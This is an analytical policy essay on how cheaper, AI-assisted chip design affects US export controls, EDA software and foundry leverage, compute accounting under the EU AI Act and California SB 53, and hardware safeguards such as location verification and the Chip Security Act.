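TPP measures arithmetic, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. If generating each token requires reading 20 gigabytes from memory, the H20's bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second would allow at most 200 tokens per second, compared with 240 for the H200. The H20's maximum speed would therefore be 83 percent of the H200's, even though the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP.

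Inference-only chips such as Jalapeño might be expected to make the problem worse, but on this point Jalapeño looks quite ordinary.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3.3 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | 3.5 |
| Jalapeño B0 | 53,600 | 15,400 | 3.5 |

Jalapeño has 3.4 times the TPP of the H200 and 3.2 times its bandwidth, so TPP gives a fair idea of how the two compare. The H20 is the exception, a general GPU that Nvidia cut down to satisfy the rule. The limit seems to have done more than specialisation to make TPP less reliable as a measure, since firms that want to sell chips below the limit have a reason to improve everything it doesn't cover.

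Wu and colleagues achieved a gain of up to 2.23 times over an A100 with equal multipliers and memory, which suggests that specialisation can make two chips with similar TPP differ by about a factor of two in useful work. That difference matters for a chip near an export limit, but not for Jalapeño, which exceeds one by a factor of 11.

The bit length in the formula causes a larger distortion. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, and so does one that does 4,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. If a model works equally well with 4-bit numbers, the second chip can do the model's arithmetic four times as fast. The weighting was reasonable when developers needed longer numbers for most work, but it becomes less so as they learn to run models at low precision, on general accelerators as well as specialised ones.

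TPP is still a good measure for some purposes. Training a model and processing a long prompt both take a lot of arithmetic, and the H20 would take several times as long as the H200 on either. Serving many users at once also takes more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory. The case for changing the measure is therefore stronger if the government wants to limit how much AI a country can run than if it mainly wants to slow the training of new models.

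Governments have replaced the performance measures used in export limits before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted a new formula for computer speed four months after the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed on it. The new formula used weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second instead of millions of theoretical operations per second.

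### Limits on memory bandwidth

The most direct remedy is to add a limit on bandwidth. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require a licence for any data-centre accelerator whose memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, whose interconnect bandwidth reaches 1,100, or whose total for the two together reaches 1,700. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit, so it would need a licence regardless of its TPP. An amendment drafted in June by members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has the same limits on arithmetic and bandwidth.

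This remedy would also remain largely effective as chip design improves. AI can help a chip waste less of its memory bandwidth, but EdgeALM, the accelerator for audio models, already uses 94 percent of its bandwidth. Once a chip uses nearly all its bandwidth, a designer can generate tokens faster only by reading less data for each one or by adding bandwidth, and the rule would count any added bandwidth. BIS's January definition also leaves little room to relabel connections, because any link to ordinary memory that doesn't count as interconnect must count as memory bandwidth.

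A bandwidth limit can't replace TPP, though. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor is controlled because of its enormous arithmetic capacity. A bandwidth limit alone would miss it, because it keeps data in on-chip memory, which the definition of memory bandwidth excludes. The limit would, however, catch chips whose buyers need fast memory for scientific computing. BIS could license those sales, but it would have more applications to examine.

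### Broader density rules

The April bill would also ban sales to China of any data-centre accelerator with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 would remain open to licensing because its density is about 19, just below the threshold. The ban makes sense as a way to catch smaller chips that together match a banned one.

It would do little about chips like the H20, whose density is only about 2.9. To cover the H20, BIS could apply the existing density limit of 1.6 to every data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more. That would also cover Nvidia's 2017 V100. Each new manufacturing process fits more computing power into the same area, so a fixed density limit gradually covers less powerful chips. AI-assisted design has the same effect on a smaller scale. If AI shrank a die by 5 percent without changing its performance, the density would rise by about 5 percent.

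### Automatic updating

Congress or BIS could also set a timetable for revising the limits, which would fix R in the formula above. If BIS revised them every 12 months and the new limits covered every new product, a chip with a new architecture would not be ready before the next revision, even if its design time were halved. A modified chip that was ready in three and a half months, like the H20, could still be sold for eight and a half months.

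An automatic formula for updating the limit is riskier than a regular review, because someone has to decide how the limit should move. A limit that rises with the best American chips preserves a relative lead but lets the restricted country's computing power grow. A fixed limit holds back each chip's absolute performance but covers more ordinary products as technology improves. The choice depends on the purpose of the control, which the United States has changed more than once since 2022.

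The April bill instead bases its limits on when a chip was first marketed. It would ban data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they reached the existing TPP limit of 4,800 or either of two lower combinations of TPP and density. Older chips would be banned only if they reached a TPP of 21,000 or a density of 21. A firm would then gain nothing by designing a new chip with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000, however quickly it could design one.

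But the same bill might make the rules slower to change. Commerce could not alter the technical limits until 24 months after it had sent Congress a required strategy on AI, and would then need approval from an interagency committee. Both past intervals were shorter than 24 months. If design time were halved, a firm that found a gap in the ban in the first month could release a chip with a new architecture in 14.5 months and sell it for at least nine. As a safeguard, the bill also requires licences for any chip that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one on BIS's list. Officials could apply that phrase to a redesigned product without setting new numerical limits, although sellers would find it harder to know in advance what they may export.

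Updates could also be based on measured performance. A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the government assess Chinese chips by their energy efficiency, cost and ability to run AI, as well as their TPP and bandwidth. This would give officials a better idea of what a chip can do, but measured performance would be awkward to use as a legal limit because it depends on software. Techniques such as speculative decoding can make the same chip several times as productive, so a chip could be under the limit when it is exported and over it after a software update, even though its peak arithmetic performance and bandwidth stay the same.

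### Rules based on use

BIS can also regulate what buyers do with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies to several data centres working together as one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

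A total of this kind is harder to get around by redesigning chips. It would take 758 H200s but only 224 Jalapeños to reach 12 million TPP, so a data centre with better chips gets fewer of them. But a chip that does more useful work per unit of TPP still provides more AI within the same total. Chips below the limits in 3A090 aren't on the control list and don't count towards the 12 million, however many the data centre has, so a rule based on use still depends on the limits for single chips. BIS would also have to find out who uses the data centre and for what, which datasheets don't show.

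## Controls on design software and on chip factories

Besides limiting the chips that China can buy, the United States tries to restrict the chips that Chinese firms can design and make, by controlling EDA software and chipmaking equipment. AI agents now do part of the work for which engineers use EDA software, but they run the same software, so automation weakens the software controls less than one might expect. Cheaper design mainly makes factories more important, because firms still need somebody to manufacture their designs.

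### Why three software firms became a point of control

EDA is a small industry, with worldwide sales of about $16 billion in 2023, compared with $103 billion for chipmaking equipment, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by Reinsch and Junusova (2025) for the Washington think tank CSIS. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are all based in the United States, although Siemens EDA has a German owner. Reinsch and Junusova put the three companies' combined share of the world market at about 70 percent in one passage and 75 percent in another, while 海外独角兽 puts it above 90 percent. The estimates probably differ in what they count as EDA. Few other firms sell tools for the whole design flow.

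A foundry describes each manufacturing process in a process design kit (PDK), a library of components and rules that EDA suppliers build into their software. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, estimate that foundries update these kits about once a month. They cite Chinese writers who say that each update also checks the customer's software licence. A firm with pirated tools would therefore end up with outdated kits, and a foundry like TSMC would notice. Richardson and Aarne think that individuals can pirate tools only for processes of 28 nm and older, though a company with Huawei's resources might be able to pirate tools for newer ones.

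| US measure | What it covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors | No end date |
| October 2022 | EDA software, AI chips and factory equipment for blacklisted Chinese companies | No end date, but companies found ways around it |
| May 2025 | Sales of EDA software to China by the three main suppliers | The government withdrew it in early July 2025 as part of a trade deal |

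A gate-all-around transistor controls current better because its gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Richardson and Aarne describe this design as necessary at 3 nm and below, but TSMC still uses the older kind of transistor at 3 nm and switched only at 2 nm. The August 2022 control was vague, and suppliers asked whether it covered software that handles both kinds of transistor. They could also sell China versions of their software without gate-all-around support.

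The 2025 measure was much broader but lasted only about six weeks. With monthly kit updates, a Chinese designer would have missed one or two, so the episode did not test the effects of a long cut-off. But it showed Chinese customers how suddenly their supply could stop.

By 2023 Huawei had 7 nm chips, which Richardson and Aarne say it developed with controlled American software. They think Chinese firms most likely get such software through shell companies, which take days to set up and can take years to shut down. Software licences can also last one to three years, so a firm that signs a contract just before a new rule may have time to finish a chip. Richardson and Aarne conclude that analysts have credited controls on design software with damage done by hardware controls, because the US government has always used the two together.

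The paper uses a weak example when it says that SMIC, China's largest foundry, gave up its 14 nm process within a year of the October 2022 rules for lack of American equipment. SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023. The general point still seems right, since nobody has seen the effect of a control on design software alone.

### Labour, programs and process data

Whether AI weakens the control depends on what it replaces: the engineers who use EDA tools, the tools themselves, or the foundry's process data.

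Agents already replace some engineering labour, but they may make designers more dependent on EDA tools. An agent that tries 20 versions of a block overnight must run the simulator and the layout program on each one, which takes more licences than a human team would need. Liu Weiping, the chairman of Empyrean, China's leading EDA supplier, told China Securities Journal in September 2026 that agents will call EDA tools rather than replace them. Liu expects design and layout tools to turn into agents, while simulators and final checks keep their present form and still need human judgement. Empyrean sells EDA tools, so Liu has an interest in this view, but Verkor's and Architect Labs' agents also call such tools. Liu also warns that agents need a lot of computing power, both at the EDA company and at the customer. American controls make computing power scarce in China, as well as EDA tools.

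AI could also help to replace the EDA programs. Coding agents are good at writing software, so a Chinese supplier could use them to fill the gaps in its range. Checking that the new programs are accurate is harder. If a timing program underestimates delays by 5 percent, its reports look normal, and the error shows up only when the manufactured chips run too slowly. The established suppliers have corrected their models using data from decades of manufactured chips, and a newcomer has to obtain such data from a foundry.

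CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that Huawei built its phone operating system on open-source software but must develop EDA tools almost from scratch. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because open-source EDA tools exist and agents can use them. According to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI model challenges EDA moat with 2-day chip design* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI demonstrated an agent, running on its Kimi K3 model, that used such tools to complete a full design flow in 48 hours. No American export rule blocks this combination of a Chinese model and open-source tools. But the open process kits that work with these tools are mostly for old manufacturing processes, like the 130 nm kit in Yoshioka's experiments, or for hypothetical ones, like the kit Verkor used for VerCore.

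AI is least able to replace the process data. A foundry gets this data by making test wafers and measuring the results, and AI cannot work out from published papers how a particular factory's transistors behave. This protects TSMC's processes but not SMIC's, because SMIC decides who gets its data. Liu says that Empyrean has built design kits for more than 70 percent of the process nodes at Chinese foundries, so for a chip made in China, the American suppliers' remaining advantage is mostly the quality of their tools.

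AI might make the software control easier to enforce. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools. 海外独角兽 reports that they plan to bundle it with computing power and tool licences. If designers came to rely on such a hosted service, the supplier could see who was using it and cut off a customer at once. Richardson and Aarne suggest moving EDA to the cloud for this reason, with checks on customers' identities, though they expect determined buyers to use false documents. Foundries' secrecy about process data would also keep many designers from using such a service.

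### What Chinese AI-assisted design has produced

The best-documented Chinese example is QiMeng, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World's First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025), citing EE Times China, reports that QiMeng completed the front-end design (the logic without the layout) of a 32-bit RISC-V processor in five hours. The processor has more than four million logic gates and performs about as well as an Intel 486 from 1989. The academy has taken the processor to tape-out, which Verkor has not done with VerCore.

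However, this processor is weak evidence about current agents. The academy's researchers had already described it in 2023, and their program worked out the circuit from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a language model. The newer QiMeng does use language models. According to a post on SemiWiki, its developers say it can design in days an autonomous-driving chip that might take a human team weeks. A complete driving chip normally takes far longer than weeks, so the claim probably covers only part of the design.

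PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) reports Empyrean's claim that AI agents cut one design task from four weeks to one. This is the source of a much broader claim, from September 2026, that AI has made Chinese chip development four times as fast. If the task came up once in a nine-month design and all other work had to wait for it, the whole design would take about 8 percent less time.

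Empyrean is also far smaller than its American rivals. In 2025 it spent 859 million yuan (about $130 million) on research, or 65 percent of its revenue. Reinsch and Junusova say that EDA firms typically spend over 30 percent of revenue on research. At 30 percent, Synopsys, which had revenue of about $7 billion, would spend about $2.1 billion, 16 times as much as Empyrean. Liu says that Empyrean's mature products cover 80 percent of the about 60 core tools needed for a chip.

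The missing tools matter more than that percentage suggests. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Levi Li, 2026) lists verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation among the gaps that Empyrean is trying to fill by buying other firms. An accelerator designer needs all of these. Empyrean plans to pay about $33 million for control of Easy-Logic, a logic optimisation specialist, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026). The planned purchase suggests that Empyrean does not expect AI agents to make conventional tools obsolete.

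### Why leverage moves to the factories

A chipmaker can ship only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows:

accelerators shipped = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packaging slots)

The number of designs doesn't appear in this formula. A better design makes each accelerator more useful, and sometimes lets it use fewer dies or stacks, but more designs don't increase the supply of wafers. As AI makes design cheaper, a government therefore gets less leverage from controlling design tools, but as much as before from controlling wafers, lithography machines, HBM or packaging.

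Forecasts from September 2025 suggest that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could limit Huawei's production of AI accelerators. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Each uses eight HBM stacks, so Huawei would need 4.8 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, could supply about two million, enough for 250,000 accelerators. Stockpiled imports could fill part of the gap. At CXMT's estimated level of supply, a design that did 10 percent more work with the same memory would add the equivalent of about 25,000 accelerators, while doubling the memory supply would allow 250,000 more.

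More recent announcements give dates but not volumes. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. CXMT has begun mass production on a new generation of its memory technology, but the two chips it unveiled are LPDDR5X, which is used mostly in phones and laptops.

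CSIS used data from SemiAnalysis to project that China would have a total of about 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, and the United States 14.3 million. (One CSIS heading has 4.8 million for China, but the parts add up to 4.6 million.) Huawei chips made up 1.9 million of the Chinese total, and most of the rest were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market. The comparison overstates China's relative position because it counts weak and strong chips equally.

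The lithography controls explain much of the shortage of logic dies. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC makes 7 nm chips on older machines by splitting a complicated pattern into simpler ones and exposing the wafer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and risks misalignment, so the factory gets fewer good dies. CSIS wrote that Huawei was reportedly testing an EUV prototype and aiming for volume production in 2027. That date now looks too early, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype had yet to make a working chip and that the government's target was 2028.

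Chinese designers hope to make up for some of this with a different kind of chip. In 2026, Huawei proposed "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of logic so that signals take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Liu says that this makes every design step a multi-layer problem and requires new EDA tools. American suppliers' experience with flat chips might be less useful for this work, and Empyrean says customers have already taped out designs with its 3D tools. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that analysts still think breaking American dominance is far from easy. Stacking also uses more silicon per chip, and China lacks silicon from advanced processes.

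Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, reports that China's leading model developers are moving further into chip design while Huawei struggles with limited capacity. AI automation will help these developers finish more designs, which will increase competition for the same wafers.

AI could also weaken the controls on factories. According to Li (2026), *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*, Beijing's city authorities plan to apply AI to wafer fabrication, packaging, equipment and materials as well as to design. AI that finds the causes of defects could raise SMIC's yield, and a rise from 40 to 50 percent would give it a quarter more good dies from the same machines. But building a new lithography machine takes years of physical experiments, which AI is less able to shorten.

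### How foundries must vet designs

A Chinese firm can avoid the limits of Chinese factories by getting a foreign foundry to make its chips. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip and denied working for Huawei. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such dies.

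BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule on how foundries must vet designs and customers. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip on a process of 16 nm or below is a controlled data-centre accelerator. The presumption no longer applies if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirms the count. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

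Designers based in Taiwan or allied countries counted as authorised automatically until April 2026. Under the rule as published, they have had to apply for approval since then. The foundry must also use a standard form to vet authorised customers that BIS has not yet approved, and report on its sales to them.

The transistor limit lets ordinary products through. Xiaomi's phone processor, which TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors. But a transistor count is only a rough guide to AI performance. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip of the same design with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the export limit of 4,800. A specialised chip could reach a higher TPP by devoting more of its transistors to arithmetic. Such a chip would still need a licence, but the foundry would be relying on the designer's account of its performance.

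If chip design became cheaper, foundries would have more designs to check, but probably not too many to manage. TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024. If it set aside 10,000 advanced wafers a month for small custom accelerators, and each design needed about 830 wafers to make 25,000 chips, it could make about 145 such designs a year. A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count almost instantly by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process. It also has the complete layout, so it could train software to look for the large, regular blocks of multipliers that accelerators contain.

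Vetting the designers is harder. A few years ago, a company with ten employees and a finished 5 nm accelerator would have looked like a front. Only two architects wrote the specification for Redwood, so tiny teams with ambitious chips may soon be normal, and foundries will lose this warning sign.

Foundries can concentrate on large orders, however, because a small one adds little to a country's computing power. A buyer who wanted two million dies in batches of 25,000 would need to place 80 orders through 80 apparently unrelated customers. AI can make 80 versions of a design look different, but each version would need its own set of masks, and AI doesn't reduce their price. At about $30 million a set for a 2 nm process, the masks would cost $2.4 billion, though those for older processes are cheaper.

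### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitution

Reinsch and Junusova argue that export controls undermine American leadership by pushing Chinese customers towards Chinese tools. They report that the three main suppliers had about 90 percent of the Chinese EDA market six years earlier, and they put the current share at nearly 70 percent in one passage and over 80 percent in another. Losing these sales leaves the suppliers with less revenue to spend on research. Customers outside China may also switch if Chinese tools become good and cheap. The US government has tried to discourage such switching. It blacklisted Empyrean in December 2024, and two months later, according to TrendForce, the Korean memory maker SK hynix was considering whether to stop using Chinese EDA software in case of American restrictions.

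Losing their Chinese revenue would hurt the suppliers without seriously weakening them. The Chinese EDA market was worth $1.69 billion in 2023. If the three firms had 80 percent of it, they earned about $1.35 billion there, roughly a ninth of their worldwide EDA sales. If they kept spending 30 percent of revenue on research, losing all of it would cut their research budgets by about $400 million a year, leaving several billion. Chinese subsidies would presumably have reduced their share somewhat even without the controls, so the controls can't account for the whole decline.

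The controls probably still slow China down at the leading edge. When Richardson and Aarne wrote, Empyrean's complete set of tools reached only 28 nm, a process for which Cadence had offered a complete set for 13 years. Liu now expects Chinese suppliers to need another three to five years before their tools work well on mainstream processes, and their share of the home market to rise from 20 percent to at least half. Liu has a strong incentive to be optimistic, yet does not forecast parity on the most advanced processes.

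Both views can be correct, because Chinese suppliers could win half the market on older chips while accelerator designers still preferred American tools. Much also depends on which controls the government chooses. A narrow, lasting control on gate-all-around software loses American suppliers few sales and covers a technology China can't yet manufacture in volume. A sudden ban on nearly everything that is withdrawn after six weeks barely delays Chinese designers and gives all of them a reason to look for another supplier. AI coding agents strengthen the case against such bans, because they will help Chinese firms write replacement software faster.

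### Which countries gain

If leverage shifts to manufacturing, countries other than the United States will gain some of it. Davidson and colleagues argue that which countries gain power from AI progress depends on the kind of progress. If rapid progress came from software alone, power would be concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If it also required better chip technology, they expect Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to share that power, because these countries have important parts of the semiconductor supply chain. If it required a huge expansion of chip production, China and the Gulf states might play a large part because of their industry and looser regulation.

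This is plausible for profits and bargaining power. TSMC already decides which customers can grow, and SK hynix and Samsung are in a similar position with HBM. Cheap design would strengthen all three companies, because more designers would bid for the same capacity.

The power to block a sale is more concentrated. The United States applies its export rules to foreign products made with American technology, which is how it cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC is also building advanced factories in Arizona. A Taiwanese or Dutch company that can charge more for its products therefore still cannot freely choose its customers.

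Countries outside the supply chain would gain more choice but not much independence. If AI did most of the engineering, a firm in India or the Gulf could afford to design its own accelerator. It would still need wafers from a Taiwanese foundry and memory from a Korean company, and the foundry would have to follow American rules when deciding whether to accept the order.

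## Counting and monitoring a more varied stock of chips

As chip design gets cheaper, more firms can order accelerators for their own use, which makes the world's computing power harder to count. Most counts are based on sales, but a firm that designs a chip for its own data centres doesn't sell it, so governments need other evidence to know who has how much compute.

### Estimating who has how much

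To estimate a firm's computing power, analysts multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance and add up the results. For Nvidia's chips, they usually estimate the number from revenue. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from one product, an average price of $25,000 would mean it sold 400,000 chips, and an average price of $40,000 would mean it sold 250,000.

Analysts can't use prices to count OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, which have no market price. They can instead estimate output from the number of wafers used. At about 60 dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers would give 300,000 chips if half the dies were usable and 480,000 if four-fifths were. That range is as wide as the one from prices, but data on purchases of memory and packaging can help narrow it.

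TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory have much better figures on nearly every advanced accelerator, including those that are never sold. They keep these figures secret, but a government can order them to report. BIS already makes foundries report sales to some designers. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule also leaves foundries and packaging firms with fewer ways to clear a chip whose designer BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

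A register of chips, like the international one that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would also have to start at the factory, because entries made by sellers would miss in-house chips. Packaging plants could record each custom chip under its first owner's name. Later changes of ownership might even be simpler to record than for Nvidia's chips, because a chip that works only with its owner's software has few other buyers.

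Electricity is the most useful evidence when nobody will say which chips a firm has. Researchers estimate a data centre's power from permits, company statements and satellite images of its cooling equipment. To convert this power into computation, they must know or guess the type of chip. The table assumes 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the host computers' power, which is about right for Jalapeño.

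| 100 megawatts filled with | Chips | Peak operations per second | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 80,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ (16-bit) | 1.3 billion |
| Jalapeño B0 | 80,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ (4-bit) | 4.3 billion |

An analyst who mistook one chip for the other would get TPP, the measure used in US export controls, wrong by a factor of 3.4 and operations per second wrong by a factor of 13.5. Analysts can avoid this mistake with Jalapeño because OpenAI has published its specifications, but a firm that sells no chips has little commercial reason to publish a datasheet.

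Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, so a government can ask them to report large customers. A developer that runs its own chips in its own building has no cloud company to report on it, so the developer has to report its own use, and the government has to check those reports against wafer supply and power consumption.

### Thresholds set by training compute

Some laws set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model rather than the number of chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

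A developer can estimate the total without referring to the hardware at all. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token. The number of operations is the same on Nvidia GPUs and custom chips.

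What better chips change is the cost. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 40 percent of that in practice and costs $2 an hour. One dollar then buys:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 / 2 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

At that price, reaching 10²⁵ costs about $13.9 million. A chip that did 1.4 times as much work per dollar, roughly the gain Microsoft reports for its Maia 200, would cut this to $9.9 million. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the original run uses about 8.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A chip that did 1.7 times as much work per watt would use 5.1 gigawatt-hours.

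If performance per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls tenfold in 6.6 years. If AI-automated design and manufacturing research made chips improve four times as fast, the same drop would take 20 months. The threshold would soon cover developers far behind the leaders, who were not the rule's intended targets.

The AI Act tells the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and gives more efficient hardware and better algorithms as examples of reasons. More efficient hardware is an argument for raising the threshold, because cheaper computation brings more developers above it, but better algorithms are an argument for lowering it, because they make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more capable than before. California's revenue condition partly avoids the problem, since a small developer doesn't acquire the heaviest duties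 just because chips got cheaper.

Inference chips can add to these totals too. According to the AI Act's preamble, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Developers also train models by having them generate many answers and reinforcing the good ones, and generating the answers is inference. OpenAI could therefore do a good part of a training run on Jalapeño, although it designed the chip to serve users.

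### Why operations are hard to compare

A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to add up operations that may not be equivalent. TPP weights each operation by the bit length of the numbers involved, but neither law does. If a 4-bit chip and a 16-bit chip have the same TPP and run at the same share of their peak speed, the 4-bit chip therefore reaches 10²⁵ operations in a quarter of the time.

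The number of bits doesn't fully describe a format either. In some 4-bit formats, a group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, and in others a group of 32 does. Chips also differ in how precisely they add up the products. Legal definitions differ too. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The same training run could therefore have a different total under each definition if a custom chip did some of the work on integers.

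Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, is a bigger problem for outsiders. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days, do 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilisation and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. For Nvidia's GPUs, researchers can take a typical value from the many training runs that developers have described. For a new custom chip, they have little data from which to estimate it.

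Regulators would do best to ask for the count based on parameters and tokens, along with the number formats used, and to check that count against the hardware estimate. If the two differ greatly, regulators would at least know what to ask about next.

### Safeguards built into chips

Chip designers can build some of the monitoring into the hardware. The most basic safeguard is a secure identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes or keeps a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check which chip signed them. This requires protected storage for the key, a small security processor and a start-up routine that accepts only firmware the manufacturer has approved. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have these parts, because customers want proof that a rented machine is genuine.

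Location verification builds on that identity. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise, but measurements from several servers can narrow it down. The result can often confirm a country or region but not a building. For a chip with a secure identity, this method requires only suitable firmware and a network of trusted servers.

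Usage limits need the most hardware. A chip might run only while it has a valid licence, stop after a fixed amount of computation until its owner renews the licence, or connect to only a limited number of other chips. The designer has to include a protected clock or counter and give the security processor a way to slow or stop the rest of the chip. A mistake in this circuitry could shut down a customer's data centre, so the industry has good reason to be wary of it.

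In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smuggling. It covers exported chips, not those an American developer keeps at home. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the department could choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chip.

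The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it decided to. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, but the stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. That seems right, since the government learns most from inspections the owner can't predict. The bill would allow but not require the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

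Industry disputes that the requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

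Foster wants the bill to pass, so this is not neutral evidence. Both statements could still be true, because a requirement that Nvidia can easily meet, since its chips already have secure identities, may be hard for a start-up designing its first accelerator.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a bill in 2027 to limit the use of advanced GPUs by requiring a licence to operate them, which would be verified before the GPUs could connect. In mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was still being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill.

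### What faster design does to safeguards

Each new type of chip needs its own version of a safeguard, and each version needs a security review. If a proper review takes 20 engineer-months, a government would need about 17 engineers to review 10 new designs a year and about 83 to review 50. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, and chip firms compete to hire them.

AI can do some of the reviewing but isn't reliable enough to do it alone. The reviewing agents in Park and colleagues' encryption project usually missed flaws planted in the circuits that handle secret keys, and a chip's secure identity depends on such circuits. Formal checks did better, so a regulator could ask designers for formal proofs as well as reviews.

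A better way to save labour is to use the same security block in many chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly developed an open one, Caliptra, that gives a chip a secure identity. If reviewing the shared block took 20 engineer-months and checking its connections took four more for each chip, 50 designs would need 220 engineer-months, compared with 1,000 if each had its own block that took 20 to review. But a flaw in the shared block would affect all 50 designs.

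Faster design also brings a required feature into use sooner. Suppose the stock of computing power doubles every year, no chips retire, and every chip made after a certain date has the feature. If the first such chips arrive d months after the requirement, the share of the stock with the feature after t months is:

1 − 2^(−(t − d)/12)

On Jalapeño's schedule, d would be 29 months, or 21 with design time halved. Four years after the requirement, the feature would cover 67 percent of computing power if d were 29 months and 79 percent if it were 21. The chips without it would amount to 5.3 times the original stock in the first case and 3.4 times in the second. Halving design time would therefore help substantially, but a lot of computing power would remain uncovered until the old chips retire.

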